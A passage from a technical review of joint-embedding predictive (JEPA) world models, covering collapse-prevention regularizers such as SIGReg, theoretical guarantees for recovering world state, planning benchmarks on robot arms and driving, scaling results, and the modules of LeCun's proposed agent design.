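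Covariance detects only straight-line relations. If one number takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is always its square, their covariance is 0 even though the second adds no information. The penalties also depend on the batch. A representation of 1,000 numbers has almost 500,000 pairs, and a batch of 16 images gives a very poor estimate of their covariances. In tests on sets of medical images, *IConE* (2026) found that competing methods typically got worse at small batch sizes. Its method keeps a permanent table with one representation for every training example and applies the penalty to the table. This removes the dependence on the batch but requires storage that grows with the data.

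### LeJEPA and its random projections

In *LeJEPA* (2025), Randall Balestriero and LeCun went further and chose a target for the whole distribution of the representations. The target is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points that follows the same bell curve in every direction. Their penalty, Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg), measures how far a batch of representations is from that target.

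Measuring this directly for a thousand numbers at once would take an impossible amount of data. SIGReg instead picks a random direction and projects every representation onto it, which leaves one number per input. It compares the distribution of these numbers with a bell curve and repeats the test for many directions. Zhu and colleagues justify this with Harald Cramér and Herman Wold's 1936 theorem that two distributions are identical if they have the same projection in every direction.

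*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) writes the test out in full. For M representations and a frequency ω, the program calculates

φ̂(ω) = (1/M) Σₘ exp(iω · rᵀvₘ)

For a standard bell curve, this average would be e^(−ω²/2). The penalty is the squared difference between the actual average and that value, averaged over all the random directions and several frequencies, with more weight on the low frequencies.

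A batch that has collapsed to 0 gives φ̂ = 1 at every frequency. At ω = 1 the bell curve gives 0.61, so the squared gap is 0.15. In a second batch, half the projections are −1 and half are +1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so VICReg's variance penalty would be zero. SIGReg's squared gap is only 0.004 at ω = 1, but it is 0.30 at ω = 2. SIGReg therefore penalizes a representation that has the right spread but the wrong shape. This may be a drawback, because some important facts have only two values, such as whether a door is locked.

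*Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) describes a LeJEPA training step for images. The encoder processes several views of each picture, such as different crops. The program averages the representations of the larger views, penalizes each view's distance from that average, adds the SIGReg term with a single weight, and updates the network. The method uses no slow copy of the encoder and no separate predictor. *LeJEPA* used it with many kinds of network, with up to nearly a billion parameters. On specialized collections such as pictures of galaxies, training directly on the collection worked better than reusing DINOv2, a large general-purpose image encoder.

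SIGReg also depends on batch size. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) calculates that a finite batch biases the penalty, so the intended round cloud may not have the lowest penalty. Sampling noise is smaller when the points lie closer together, which slightly favours too little spread. The calculation covers only representations already close to the target and does not prove that SIGReg prevents collapse when they start farther away.

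*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, November 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism. It shows that SIGReg does not reach its Gaussian target in practice and argues that it should not, because the target conflicts with the rest of the loss. In a round Gaussian cloud, a point's distance from the centre is independent of its direction. But two representations separated by a given angle are further apart the further they are from the centre. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving a picture's representations towards the centre when its views disagree, which makes distance depend on direction. The paper's replacement for SIGReg, PolarReg, sets the distributions of distance and direction but lets the two depend on each other. On ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer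 passes through the data.

Other researchers have also proposed alternatives to this particular test. *KerJEPA*, by Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues, derives a family of penalties that includes LeJEPA's. *Weak-SIGReg* (2026) constrains only the covariance, on the hypothesis that this is mostly enough to stop partial collapse, though it studies networks trained on labelled data. *CF-JEPA* instead keeps SIGReg and adds an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a network to infer an action from the representations before and after it. This loss directly trains the encoder to keep information about what the agent can change, which neither a Gaussian shape nor a low prediction error ensures.

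Even a perfect SIGReg would not solve the problem of the ball on the ridge. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) explains that SIGReg controls the distribution of all representations pooled together, whereas the ball's problem concerns the possible targets for a single context. SIGReg can stop the encoder from merging the two outcomes, but the predictor will still guess the point halfway between them. The paper also constructs a case in which the pooled distribution approaches a perfect Gaussian while the context and target representations share almost no information.

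### When a JEPA recovers the true state of its world

A JEPA that avoids collapse has some information in its representation, but not necessarily the true state of the world, such as the positions and speeds of objects. Until late May 2026, there was no mathematical answer to whether JEPAs learn that state. Tech Times reported two preprints from LeCun's circle that month, one with a proof and one showing that current models are brittle.

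The proof is in Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. They imagine a world whose state s consists of N numbers. Some unknown process, such as a camera, turns the state into the data that the encoder receives. From one moment to the next, the state changes according to

s′ = ρ·s + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next. The state itself also follows an isotropic Gaussian. Training makes the representations of successive moments as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that the loss then cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if the representation equals Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection.

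Distorting the representation makes it harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a linear feature of the state has a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, while a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic one 0.9³ = 0.73. Any nonlinearity in the representation therefore raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard background results as given.

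They also proved that the result holds approximately when training stops a little short of the minimum. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance of the representation differs from the ideal by ε, the average squared error in the recovered state is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the limit is about 0.12, on a scale where each variable has a variance of 1. In simulations that met the assumptions, SIGReg recovered more than 99.9% of the variation in states of up to 2,048 numbers. VICReg did equally well, which fits the theory, since the proof requires only the right covariance. For states of 4,096 numbers, SIGReg recovered 66% of the variation with a batch of 256 and 99.9% with a batch of 1,024.

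The assumptions are demanding. The variables must be independent of one another, their distribution must stay the same over time, and each must change by a predictable part plus independent noise. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, in worlds of this kind, straight-line recovery is guaranteed only if the state is Gaussian. If it is not, the best representation may keep the order of positions but not the distances between them, like a ruler with unevenly spaced marks.

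One argument for the Gaussian assumption is that quantities made up of many small influences tend to follow a bell curve. This is reasonable for temperature or traffic density, but much less convincing for whether a hand is touching a cup, which is either true or false and matters a great deal to a robot.

Klindt and colleagues used a simulated two-jointed arm to test what happens when the assumptions fail. The true joint angles explained 95% of the variation in the representation when they were drawn from a Gaussian, but never more than half when the images came from an arm pursuing goals. Even then, a linear readout could in the best case recover about 80% of the variation in each joint. The researchers suggest collecting training data through near-random movement, but this is hard to do at the scale LeCun has in mind because most available video shows people doing things on purpose.

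Another difficulty is that rotation may mix several facts about the world in each number of the representation. A planner that compares distances works as well with Qs as with s, because rotation leaves distances unchanged. But *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If one number mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. No test of the distribution can find the right rotation, because a round cloud looks the same after any rotation.

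Zheng and colleagues therefore look at which parts of the data each variable affects. If the cup's position changes one set of pixels and the knife's position changes another, a number that mixes the two will affect both sets. Their method takes a trained encoder and searches for the rotation of its representation in which each number affects as few parts of the data as possible. They prove that this recovers the individual variables, apart from their order and sign, provided that no two variables affect exactly the same parts and that the effects do not cancel out. The proof assumes that the representation is already correct up to rotation, so it also depends on the conditions of the earlier theorem. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) gives a related theorem about representations shared between text and images.

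### Guarantees for actions and plans

The May theorem does not include actions. Kaplowitz and colleagues extend it to worlds in which each action changes the state in its own linear way, with Gaussian noise, and they again recover the state up to a rotation. With the encoder then fixed, a simple estimate of each action's effect approaches the true effect given enough fresh examples. Their proof requires the action to be independent of the state, but nearly every competent agent chooses actions based on the state, as a driver does when braking for a bend.

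Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, take a different route and ask how much a flawed model harms planning. They measure harm as regret, the difference between the chance of reaching the goal with the best possible plan and with the plan the model chose. For a plan of T steps, they prove that

average regret ≤ 2cT·√R

where R is the model's remaining training error for the worst action and c depends on the environment. Planning therefore improves as training error falls, but the limit rises with every extra step. If it is 0.05 for each step, it reaches 0.5 after 10 steps. After 20 it is 1, and since regret is a difference between two probabilities, the bound then rules out nothing.

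Their analysis also expresses LeCun's preference for short representations mathematically. A longer representation can capture more of what happens next, but learning it takes more data. Predicting the raw input is the extreme case, in which the representation loses nothing but limited data causes the largest error. This favours a JEPA most when data are scarce, and its advantage should shrink as data increase. The results are upper limits on error, so they cannot prove that one method will beat the other.

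For plans of more than one step, Cui and colleagues assume that the current observation and the action completely determine the next observation, which they say matches real physical systems. But even if physics is deterministic, a camera does not record everything that affects what happens next. LeCun's own example of a pen about to fall from a hand depends on this missing information. The proof therefore does not cover the uncertain futures that motivated the JEPA.

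The brittleness preprint that Tech Times describes appears to be *stable-worldmodel* (2026). In a simulated block-pushing task, mild changes to the scene's appearance sharply reduced the planning success of most of the models tested. Prediction error was also a poor predictor of which plans would succeed. These results are consistent with the theorems, which assume that the world stays the same after training and give only an upper limit on regret, but they mean that a low loss is weak evidence that a model will work in a new setting.

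### Reading the loss as a likelihood

In November 2026 Hu and colleagues returned to the problem of the averaged future. They train the predictor by denoising, the technique behind many image generators, but apply it to representations. They add random noise to the target's representation, and the predictor learns to restore the clean version from the noisy one, the context and the actions. Its outputs can be used to calculate the score, which is the direction in which the probability of a representation rises fastest.

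For the ball, the predictor's best prediction from a noisy value n is tanh(n/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and tanh is a function that runs from −1 to +1. If n is 0.8 and σ² is 100, the noisy value contains almost no information, and the best prediction is 0.008, close to the earlier average of 0. If σ² is 0.1 instead, the best prediction is almost exactly +1, because the noise is small and 0.8 is much closer to +1 than to −1. On this reading, an ordinary JEPA is the special case in which the noise hides the target completely.

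This changes how a robot can choose between actions. Suppose the goal is to move the ball to +1. One action sends it to −1 or +1 with equal chance, and another always sends it to 0.5. The usual method compares the goal with the average result of each action, which is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The squared distances are 1 and 0.25, so it picks the second action, which never reaches the goal. Hu and colleagues instead add noise to the goal and measure how well the predictor restores it for each action. At low noise, the predictor restores +1 almost perfectly for the first action but still outputs 0.5 for the second. They show that a suitably weighted sum of this error over noise levels is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the goal, so a low value means that the action makes the goal probable. In a test where actions had uncertain outcomes, their method reached the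 goal in 86% of cases, compared with 38% for the distance method.

The limit is exact only if the predictor has learned the score perfectly. For goals further ahead than the training horizon, the method ranks the correct action no better than chance. Denoising does not prevent collapse either. If every target has the same representation, the predictor can restore it without learning anything, so Hu and colleagues kept the slow copy and the variance penalty when they trained the encoder.

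This method also weakens LeCun's distinction between JEPAs and generative AI. To handle an uncertain future, its predictor learns to generate possible futures by repeatedly removing noise, much as an image generator does, but it generates representations instead of images. LeCun's objection to predicting every pixel still applies to other systems.

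## What the prototypes have learned from video and how well they plan

A low training loss proves little, so researchers test the trained encoder on tasks it wasn't trained on. They usually freeze the encoder and train only a small network, called a probe, to predict the answer from the encoder's representations. A good score means the representations already contained the relevant information in a usable form. Action-conditioned models face a harder test, because a robot has to use their predictions to reach a goal.

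### Recognizing and anticipating actions

At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained encoders of 300 million to 1 billion parameters on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of internet video. Nine months later Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, went up to 2 billion parameters and added 142 million images. Their results for the largest version of each model, next to the best other model on each test, were:

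| Test | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing hand movements (Something-Something v2) | 77.3 | 77.7 | 71.1 |
| Anticipating kitchen actions (Epic-Kitchens-100) | 39.7 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
| Recognizing activities (Kinetics-400) | 87.3 | 87.7 | 89.4 |
| Recognizing objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 85.1 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| Outlining objects (ADE20K) | 24.4 | 47.9 | 54.8 |
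| Error in estimating distance (NYUv2; lower is better) | 0.642 | 0.307 | 0.309 |

Both models do best where motion matters. A single frame of a hand on a cup does not show whether the hand is pushing the cup or letting go of it, so the hand-movement test requires several frames. In Kinetics-400, one frame is often enough to identify the activity, and InternVideo2, which learned mainly from video paired with text, still scores higher than both models.

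In the kitchen test, the model receives video that ends one second before the next action begins. The probe picks five candidates from 3,568 possible actions, and the right one is among them about 40% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The previous best system used a language model and had 8 billion parameters. V-JEPA 2's accuracy falls when it predicts further ahead, and Assran and colleagues do not know how well it would do outside kitchens.

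V-JEPA 2.1 improved most over V-JEPA 2 at outlining objects and estimating distances. V-JEPA 2's loss covered only the hidden patches of a video, so the encoder could use the visible patches to summarize the whole scene, and simple readouts could recover little local detail from them. Mur-Labadia and colleagues applied the loss to the visible patches too. In a 300-million-parameter encoder, this raised the outlining score from 22.2 to 33.8 but lowered accuracy on hand movements from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several layers inside the encoder brought that accuracy back to 72.1%. What a JEPA keeps therefore depends on details of the loss, so LeCun's argument that it keeps what matters and drops the rest is too simple, since the developers chose those details by testing the model on the tasks they cared about.

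It is also unclear whether a JEPA needs to avoid pixels altogether. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) train a teacher network to predict pixels, freeze it, then train a second network to predict the teacher's representations. With the same pretraining compute, the second network beat V-JEPA 2 in probe tests, even when the teacher was small and mediocre. Pixel prediction may be a poor final goal, but a teacher trained on it evidently provides good enough targets for the second network.

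### Surprise at impossible events

Infants tend to look longer at impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and psychologists take the longer look as a sign of surprise. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model's predictor estimates the representations of the coming frames, and surprise is measured as the distance between this estimate and the representations of the actual frames. Each test item pairs two nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. The model passes if the measured surprise is greater for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

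V-JEPA scored 98% on a set of such pairs called IntPhys, 66% on another called GRASP and 62% on a third called InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two language models that accept video. A version of V-JEPA with only 115 million parameters still beat chance, and so did one trained on only 128 hours of video.

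The 98% is a best-case score, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the best result for each model and physical property. On GRASP and InfLevel, V-JEPA scored closer to chance than to perfect. In a closer analysis, it detected vanishing objects and missing support well, but it was not significantly better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects pass through each other. The researchers suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow such events. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, suggests instead that training on visual data alone may be the limitation.

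The comparison with language models was also uneven. The language models had to say which video was impossible, while the researchers scored V-JEPA by comparing two numbers they had calculated from its predictions. A language model might contain the relevant knowledge and still fail to put it into words.

On at least one newer test, the advantage over language models has disappeared. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (November 2026), Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues introduced JEP-AV, a JEPA from Meta that processes video and sound in a single encoder. It predicts how closely the target resembles each of a set of learned prototypes instead of predicting the target's exact representation, so it can ignore small variations. They tested it on IntPhys-X, which requires a model to match what it sees with what it hears and can't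 be solved from pictures or sound alone. On the tasks that do not depend on earlier examples, JEP-AV averaged 65.5% and Google's Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3%, while people scored between 84% and 99%.

JEP-AV still beat every other model that learns representations without text. But LeCun's supporters can no longer cite the near-chance scores of early 2025 as evidence of what language models cannot do. In the most recent results, the best JEPA performs about as well as a leading language model, and both score well below people.

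### Planning in representation space

The usual way to plan with an action-conditioned JEPA is model predictive control. A program encodes the current camera picture as z₀ and a picture of the desired result as z_g. It samples many sequences of T actions, runs the predictor along each sequence, and measures how far from the goal the last prediction ends up:

ẑ₀ = z₀, ẑₖ = P(ẑₖ₋₁, aₖ)

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖

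The robot carries out only the first action of the best-scoring sequence. It then takes a new picture, and the program plans again from there.

Suppose a gripper moves along a rail and its representation is simply its position. It is at 2, the goal is at 9, and one action can move it by at most 3. The program samples four plans of two steps:

| First action | Second action | Predicted end | Distance from goal |
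|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Most of these planners improve the guesses with the cross-entropy method. The program keeps the best few plans, here (3, 1) and (2, 3), and averages them to get (2.5, 2). It then samples the next batch around this average and repeats. After several rounds, the average is close to (3, 3), which should move the gripper to 8, as near to the goal as two steps can get. The robot makes the first move of 3, but the gripper slips and stops at 4.5 instead of 5. The program then plans again from a new picture, which shows the gripper at 4.5, so the next plan corrects for the slip.

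Replanning corrects for steps the robot has already taken, but each new plan still relies on predictions of predictions. Suppose every step adds an error of 1 cm and multiplies the existing error by a factor g:

eₖ = g·eₖ₋₁ + 1 cm

| g | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 cm | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
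| 1.2 | 1 cm | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

The factor is below 1 when small differences shrink, as when a block slides to rest against a wall, and above 1 when they grow, as when a cup stands at the edge of a table. A planner for household work would face both situations. The search also gets harder as plans get longer. With 10 options for each action, there are 10 one-step plans and 100 million eight-step plans.

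### Robot arms

For their robot experiments, Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video. The video came from Droid, a public collection of recordings of a robot arm steered by people using remote control, and included failed attempts. The encoder turns each picture into about 360,000 numbers. An action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

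They then ran the model on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without any further training. The comparison was with Octo, a robot policy that learns by imitating demonstrations, which they had also trained on Droid. Each figure is the share of successes in 20 trials, 10 in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
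| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn mostly from watching and then control a robot in a new room after very little robot data. But the robot had a good deal of human help with the placing tasks. A person broke each task into parts by supplying three goal pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and at its destination. The program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, and the planner searched only one action ahead. The robot also succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, which is odd because placing begins with a grasp. The extra goal pictures may have helped, or the two tests may have counted success differently.

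The planner was also slow. It tried 800 actions in each of 10 rounds and took 16 seconds to choose one, so the 18 steps of a placing task took almost five minutes. Assran and colleagues adapted a video generator called Cosmos to the same job, and it took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates. By those figures, evaluating one candidate took about 2 milliseconds with the JEPA and 300 with Cosmos. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position in 80% of trials but never placed an object. In this comparison, planning with representations, as LeCun prefers, had a clear practical advantage over planning with pictures.

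V-JEPA 2.1 raised the success rate for grasping a cup from 60% to 70% with the same one-step planner, and to 80% when planning eight steps ahead. With V-JEPA 2, planning further ahead had made the results worse. That fits the idea that better spatial detail slows the growth of errors. However, each percentage comes from 10 trials, so the whole improvement is two more successful grasps. The success rate for placing stayed at 80%. According to Mur-Labadia and colleagues, the remaining failures came from the gripper closing too early or opening slightly on the way.

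### When distance to the goal misleads

This kind of planner treats a shorter distance between representations as real progress. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall look almost the same to an overhead camera, but the route between them may be long. A robot that always reduces the distance between representations can get stuck at the wall.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that distance reflects the number of steps still to go. They define the value of state s for goal g as

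V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

When s is not the goal, training pushes V(s, g) towards −1 + γ·V(s′, g), where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. If the next state is 5 steps from the goal, the current state should be about 6 steps away. The training data come from random wandering, so the loss gives more weight to transitions that turned out better than expected.

The tests used a small room with a door in a dividing wall, and mazes on a four-by-four grid, with layouts that did not occur in training. A standard JEPA with variance and covariance penalties succeeded in 89% of the room tasks when the recorded movements were large, 55% when they were small, and 54% of the maze tasks. The best value-trained model reached 96%, 71% and 63% on the same three tests. It used a "quasi-distance", which can be longer in one direction than the other, just as climbing onto a ledge is harder than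 falling off it. A JEPA that relied on a slowly updated copy of its encoder solved only 4% of the mazes.

The best results came from training the encoder on value alone and adding the predictor afterwards. When the encoder learned from value and prediction together, success in the mazes fell from 63% to 43%. This counts against LeCun's view that a good representation for planning comes from learning to predict. Destrade and colleagues expect prediction to be more useful in worlds with random events, which they did not test. Their networks have 3.5 million parameters in total, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

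Hu and colleagues' denoising cost addresses the same weakness and works on a real robot arm. With the same predictor design, data and training budget, the arm completed 60 of 100 trials when the planner used distance to a goal picture and 85 when it used the denoising cost. It completed 94 with typed instructions instead of a picture. In CALVIN, a simulated table-top benchmark, their model completed 63% of 1,011 tasks from the written instruction alone, against 31% for the distance method with a goal picture. Earlier robots' apparent failures to predict were probably due in part to poor use of the predictions.

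### Driving and longer tasks

Driving makes the cost of planning especially obvious, because a car cannot stop for a minute to think. Zhu and colleagues compared their driving model with three earlier designs:

- DINO-WM predicts the representations that a frozen image encoder assigns to each patch of the picture.
- JEPA-WM works in a similar way, with the design choices that did best in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, a study by Basile Terver, LeCun and others.
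- LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together from scratch, with SIGReg to prevent collapse. The version for driving compresses each picture into a single representation.

All the models learned from 10 hours of driving and chose among 256 possible paths for the next four seconds. The driving score combines safety with progress and comfort, and higher is better:

| Model | Planning time | Average distance from the true end point | Driving score |
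|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.7 s | 12.4 m | 48.3 |
| DINO-WM | 91.8 s | 3.9 m | 68.3 |
| JEPA-WM | 101.0 s | 4.0 m | 74.2 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 s | 4.2 m | 76.6 |

These figures come from 100 scenes, because testing the slow models on all 12,146 would have taken more than 10 days. The comparison may also have been unfair to LeWorldModel, which was trained from scratch and in batches of 8, against 64 for DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. SIGReg works less well with small batches.

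None of these systems could drive a car yet. The goal in each test was the picture the camera took four seconds later, which a car would not have in advance. On the full set of scenes, the best version of AD-E2E-JEPA scored 72.9 and needed 18 seconds to compare 8,192 paths. Systems that imitate human drivers score up to 91.7 on the same benchmark. The best of them, WA-JEPA, also uses joint-embedding prediction during training, which suggests that for now JEPAs are more useful in driving for learning representations than for planning.

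Terver's study has another unfavourable result for the video programme. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the image encoder DINOv3 was a better basis for planning than V-JEPA 2, possibly because DINOv3 preserves more spatial detail. V-JEPA 2.1 was meant to close that gap, but it appeared after the study.

Another way to save time is to skip the search. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) uses a JEPA to predict the next state and a second network to generate the movements directly, which takes 10 to 14 milliseconds per decision on a laptop-class chip. In results from a single training run, the small model completed 40% of 200 long tasks in simulation, a lower rate than earlier policies achieved on the same benchmark.

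Prediction over larger units of action seems more promising for longer tasks. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues let one prediction cover a whole skill, such as moving a block onto another, which takes the simulated arm 256 control steps. A task of six skills then needs six predictions instead of more than 1,500. Their best version solved over 90% of tasks requiring up to six skills but did worse on longer ones, which required up to 14. On these longer tasks, the world model was still accurate enough, but the planner failed because it could not search through all the combinations.

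This version received the exact positions of the blocks instead of camera images, and its planner used rules written by people to determine which skills were possible at each point. A version that learned its own list of skills did equally well on single skills, but on tasks of two to five skills its success rate was only half to three quarters as high. A related design, HWM, learns predictors at several time scales and uses the slower predictors to set intermediate goals for the faster ones. In principle, a person no longer has to supply the intermediate images that V-JEPA 2-AC relied on.

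Villar-Corrales and colleagues also found an advantage over longer distances when they compared a predictor trained on JEP-AV's representations with diffusion models, which generate predictions by denoising. In simulated navigation, the methods performed similarly when the goal was two seconds away. The predictor did better when the goal was more than nine seconds away, which is a long horizon for these models but a very short one for a household robot. It chose a successful path in 39.6% of cases, against at most 26.9% for the diffusion models. For goals specified by a sound, it succeeded in 19.1% of cases, against 5.0%.

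### What happens when the scene changes

The block-pushing experiments in *stable-worldmodel* showed that mild changes in appearance could ruin plans that had worked before. On real robots, V-JEPA 2-AC is similarly sensitive to camera position. It has to infer from the camera picture which direction is "forward" for the arm, but the robot's base is often out of view, so the picture lacks the information it needs. Although the model needed no new training in the new laboratories, Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments.

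How serious this is depends on the cause. If the model has seen too few camera angles, more varied data should help, and 62 hours of training video is very little. But the encoder had already learned from more than a million hours of video filmed from many positions, and the predictor still does not infer direction consistently. A robot could measure its camera's position and pass it to the model as an extra input, as engineers have long done. That would solve this problem without showing that the model can infer such things on its own.

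### How performance grows with size and data

Assran and colleagues measured how much each kind of scaling added to V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six recognition tests. The initial 300-million-parameter model scored 84.2%. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 point, and enlarging the model to a billion parameters added 1.5. Training almost three times as long added 0.8, and using longer, higher-resolution clips added 0.7. Together these changes raised accuracy to 88.2% and cut the error rate by a quarter. Clips longer than 64 frames brought no further improvement.

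Anticipation of kitchen actions improved more clearly with model size, from 32.7% at 300 million parameters to 36.5% at 600 million and 38.0% at one billion. Assran and colleagues describe this growth as linear, but the first 300 million extra parameters added 3.8 points and the next 400 million only 1.5. In V-JEPA 2.1, going from one to two billion parameters added 2.4 points. Larger models are reliably better, but each extra parameter helps less, as in most neural networks.

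This is far from the scaling laws that developers of language models use, which are equations that predict the loss of a very large training run from many small ones. The video results cover a sevenfold range of sizes, and several things vary at once. Li and colleagues at Apple also found that better methods can raise accuracy without more computation.

There is less evidence for planning, and it is less encouraging. When Zhu and colleagues increased their driving data from 10 to 70 hours, the average distance from the true end point fell only from 4.5 to 4.0 metres. Training the model on its own chains of eight predictions had helped much more, cutting the distance from 6.3 to 4.5 metres with no extra data. This is one model on one task, but robot and driving data are expensive, so a method that gains little from seven times as much data would be costly to improve by adding data alone.

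All these models are much smaller than leading language models. Assran and colleagues estimated that training V-JEPA 2 entirely on long, high-resolution clips would take about 60 years on a single graphics processor. They cut this to about seven years, or less than three days on a thousand processors, by starting with short, low-resolution clips. The leading AI companies do not publish the size of their language models, but Meta did so for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as V-JEPA 2.1. Training it took roughly 500 times as many processor hours as training V-JEPA 2, on faster chips. To forecast what a JEPA of that size could do, a developer would have to extrapolate 200-fold from measurements of models that differ in size by a factor of seven at most.

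## The complete agent design, its unbuilt parts and the claim that it is safe by construction

These prototypes consist of an encoder, a predictor and a search program, which make up roughly half of the agent design in LeCun's 2022 paper. Making them larger would not add the other half, which would set the agent's goals and limits and store what it learns. LeCun's claim that the agent would be safe depends mostly on this less developed half.

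### One task through six modules

LeCun divides the agent into a configurator, a perception module, a world model, a cost module, an actor and a short-term memory. Such an agent might control a household robot that someone asks to bring a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room.

The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. It primes perception to look for bottles and doorways, and it makes reaching the kitchen the first subgoal. Perception turns the camera picture into a representation, and the memory adds what the camera can't show, such as where the bottle was last. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, the world model predicts the state s after each one, and the cost module gives every predicted state a number:

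C(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + … + v₁·TC₁(s) + v₂·TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which developers write and training never changes. They might penalise excessive force on the arm or a low battery, and Meta AI's summary of the paper also lists violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The TC terms belong to the critic, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

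The actor changes the sequence until the total cost stops falling. The robot then makes the first movement and plans again, as in the prototypes. Once the bottle is in the dining room, the memory changes its entries for the bottle and the two rooms and leaves everything else alone. It also keeps each state together with its intrinsic cost, and the critic trains on these records:

loss = (TC(sₜ) − IC(sₜ₊ₖ))²

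If the arm hits the door frame k steps after a tight turn, the critic learns to give tight turns a high cost.

Planning this way is slow. Because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. After many trips, it can train a fast policy to copy its plans, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

### What exists and what does not

By late 2026 researchers had built some version of most of the modules, but usually a much simpler one than LeCun described:

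| Module | Published work | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Encoders trained on video | Changing what the encoder looks for to suit the task |
| World model | Predictors that work over seconds, or over a few skills | One predictor that a controller can adapt to any task |
| Cost | Distance to a goal picture; learned estimates of the steps remaining | A fixed intrinsic cost with general guardrails |
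| Actor | Search over short sequences; networks that speed up or replace the search | Systematic search through different readings of an ambiguous scene |
| Memory | Corrections that last for one episode | A lasting record that the agent updates piece by piece |
| Configurator | Networks that propose subgoals after learning from demonstrations | Breaking up an unfamiliar task and adjusting the other modules to it |

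LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and left open how it could learn to divide a task into subgoals. When he and Manyika discussed models with several levels of abstraction in the *Daedalus* dialogue four years later, he said that deciding which level to use for each problem was "a different story". When V-JEPA 2-AC placed objects, a person divided the task into subgoals by supplying the goal pictures.

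*FF-JEPA* (2026) automates some of it. One network learns from demonstrations of a task, without any record of the actions, to propose the next few intermediate states. The planner tries several proposals, follows the one with the lowest planning cost, then gets new ones. This could replace the person who supplies the goal pictures, but only for tasks that somebody has already demonstrated.

### Long plans, lasting memory and learning during use

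A successor to language models would have to plan over hours or days. LeCun would plan a journey to work by splitting it into smaller and smaller steps, down to the control of single muscles. If the lowest level of planning moves a robot every tenth of a second and each level plans ten steps at a time, three levels cover 100 seconds, and a job lasting an hour needs five levels.

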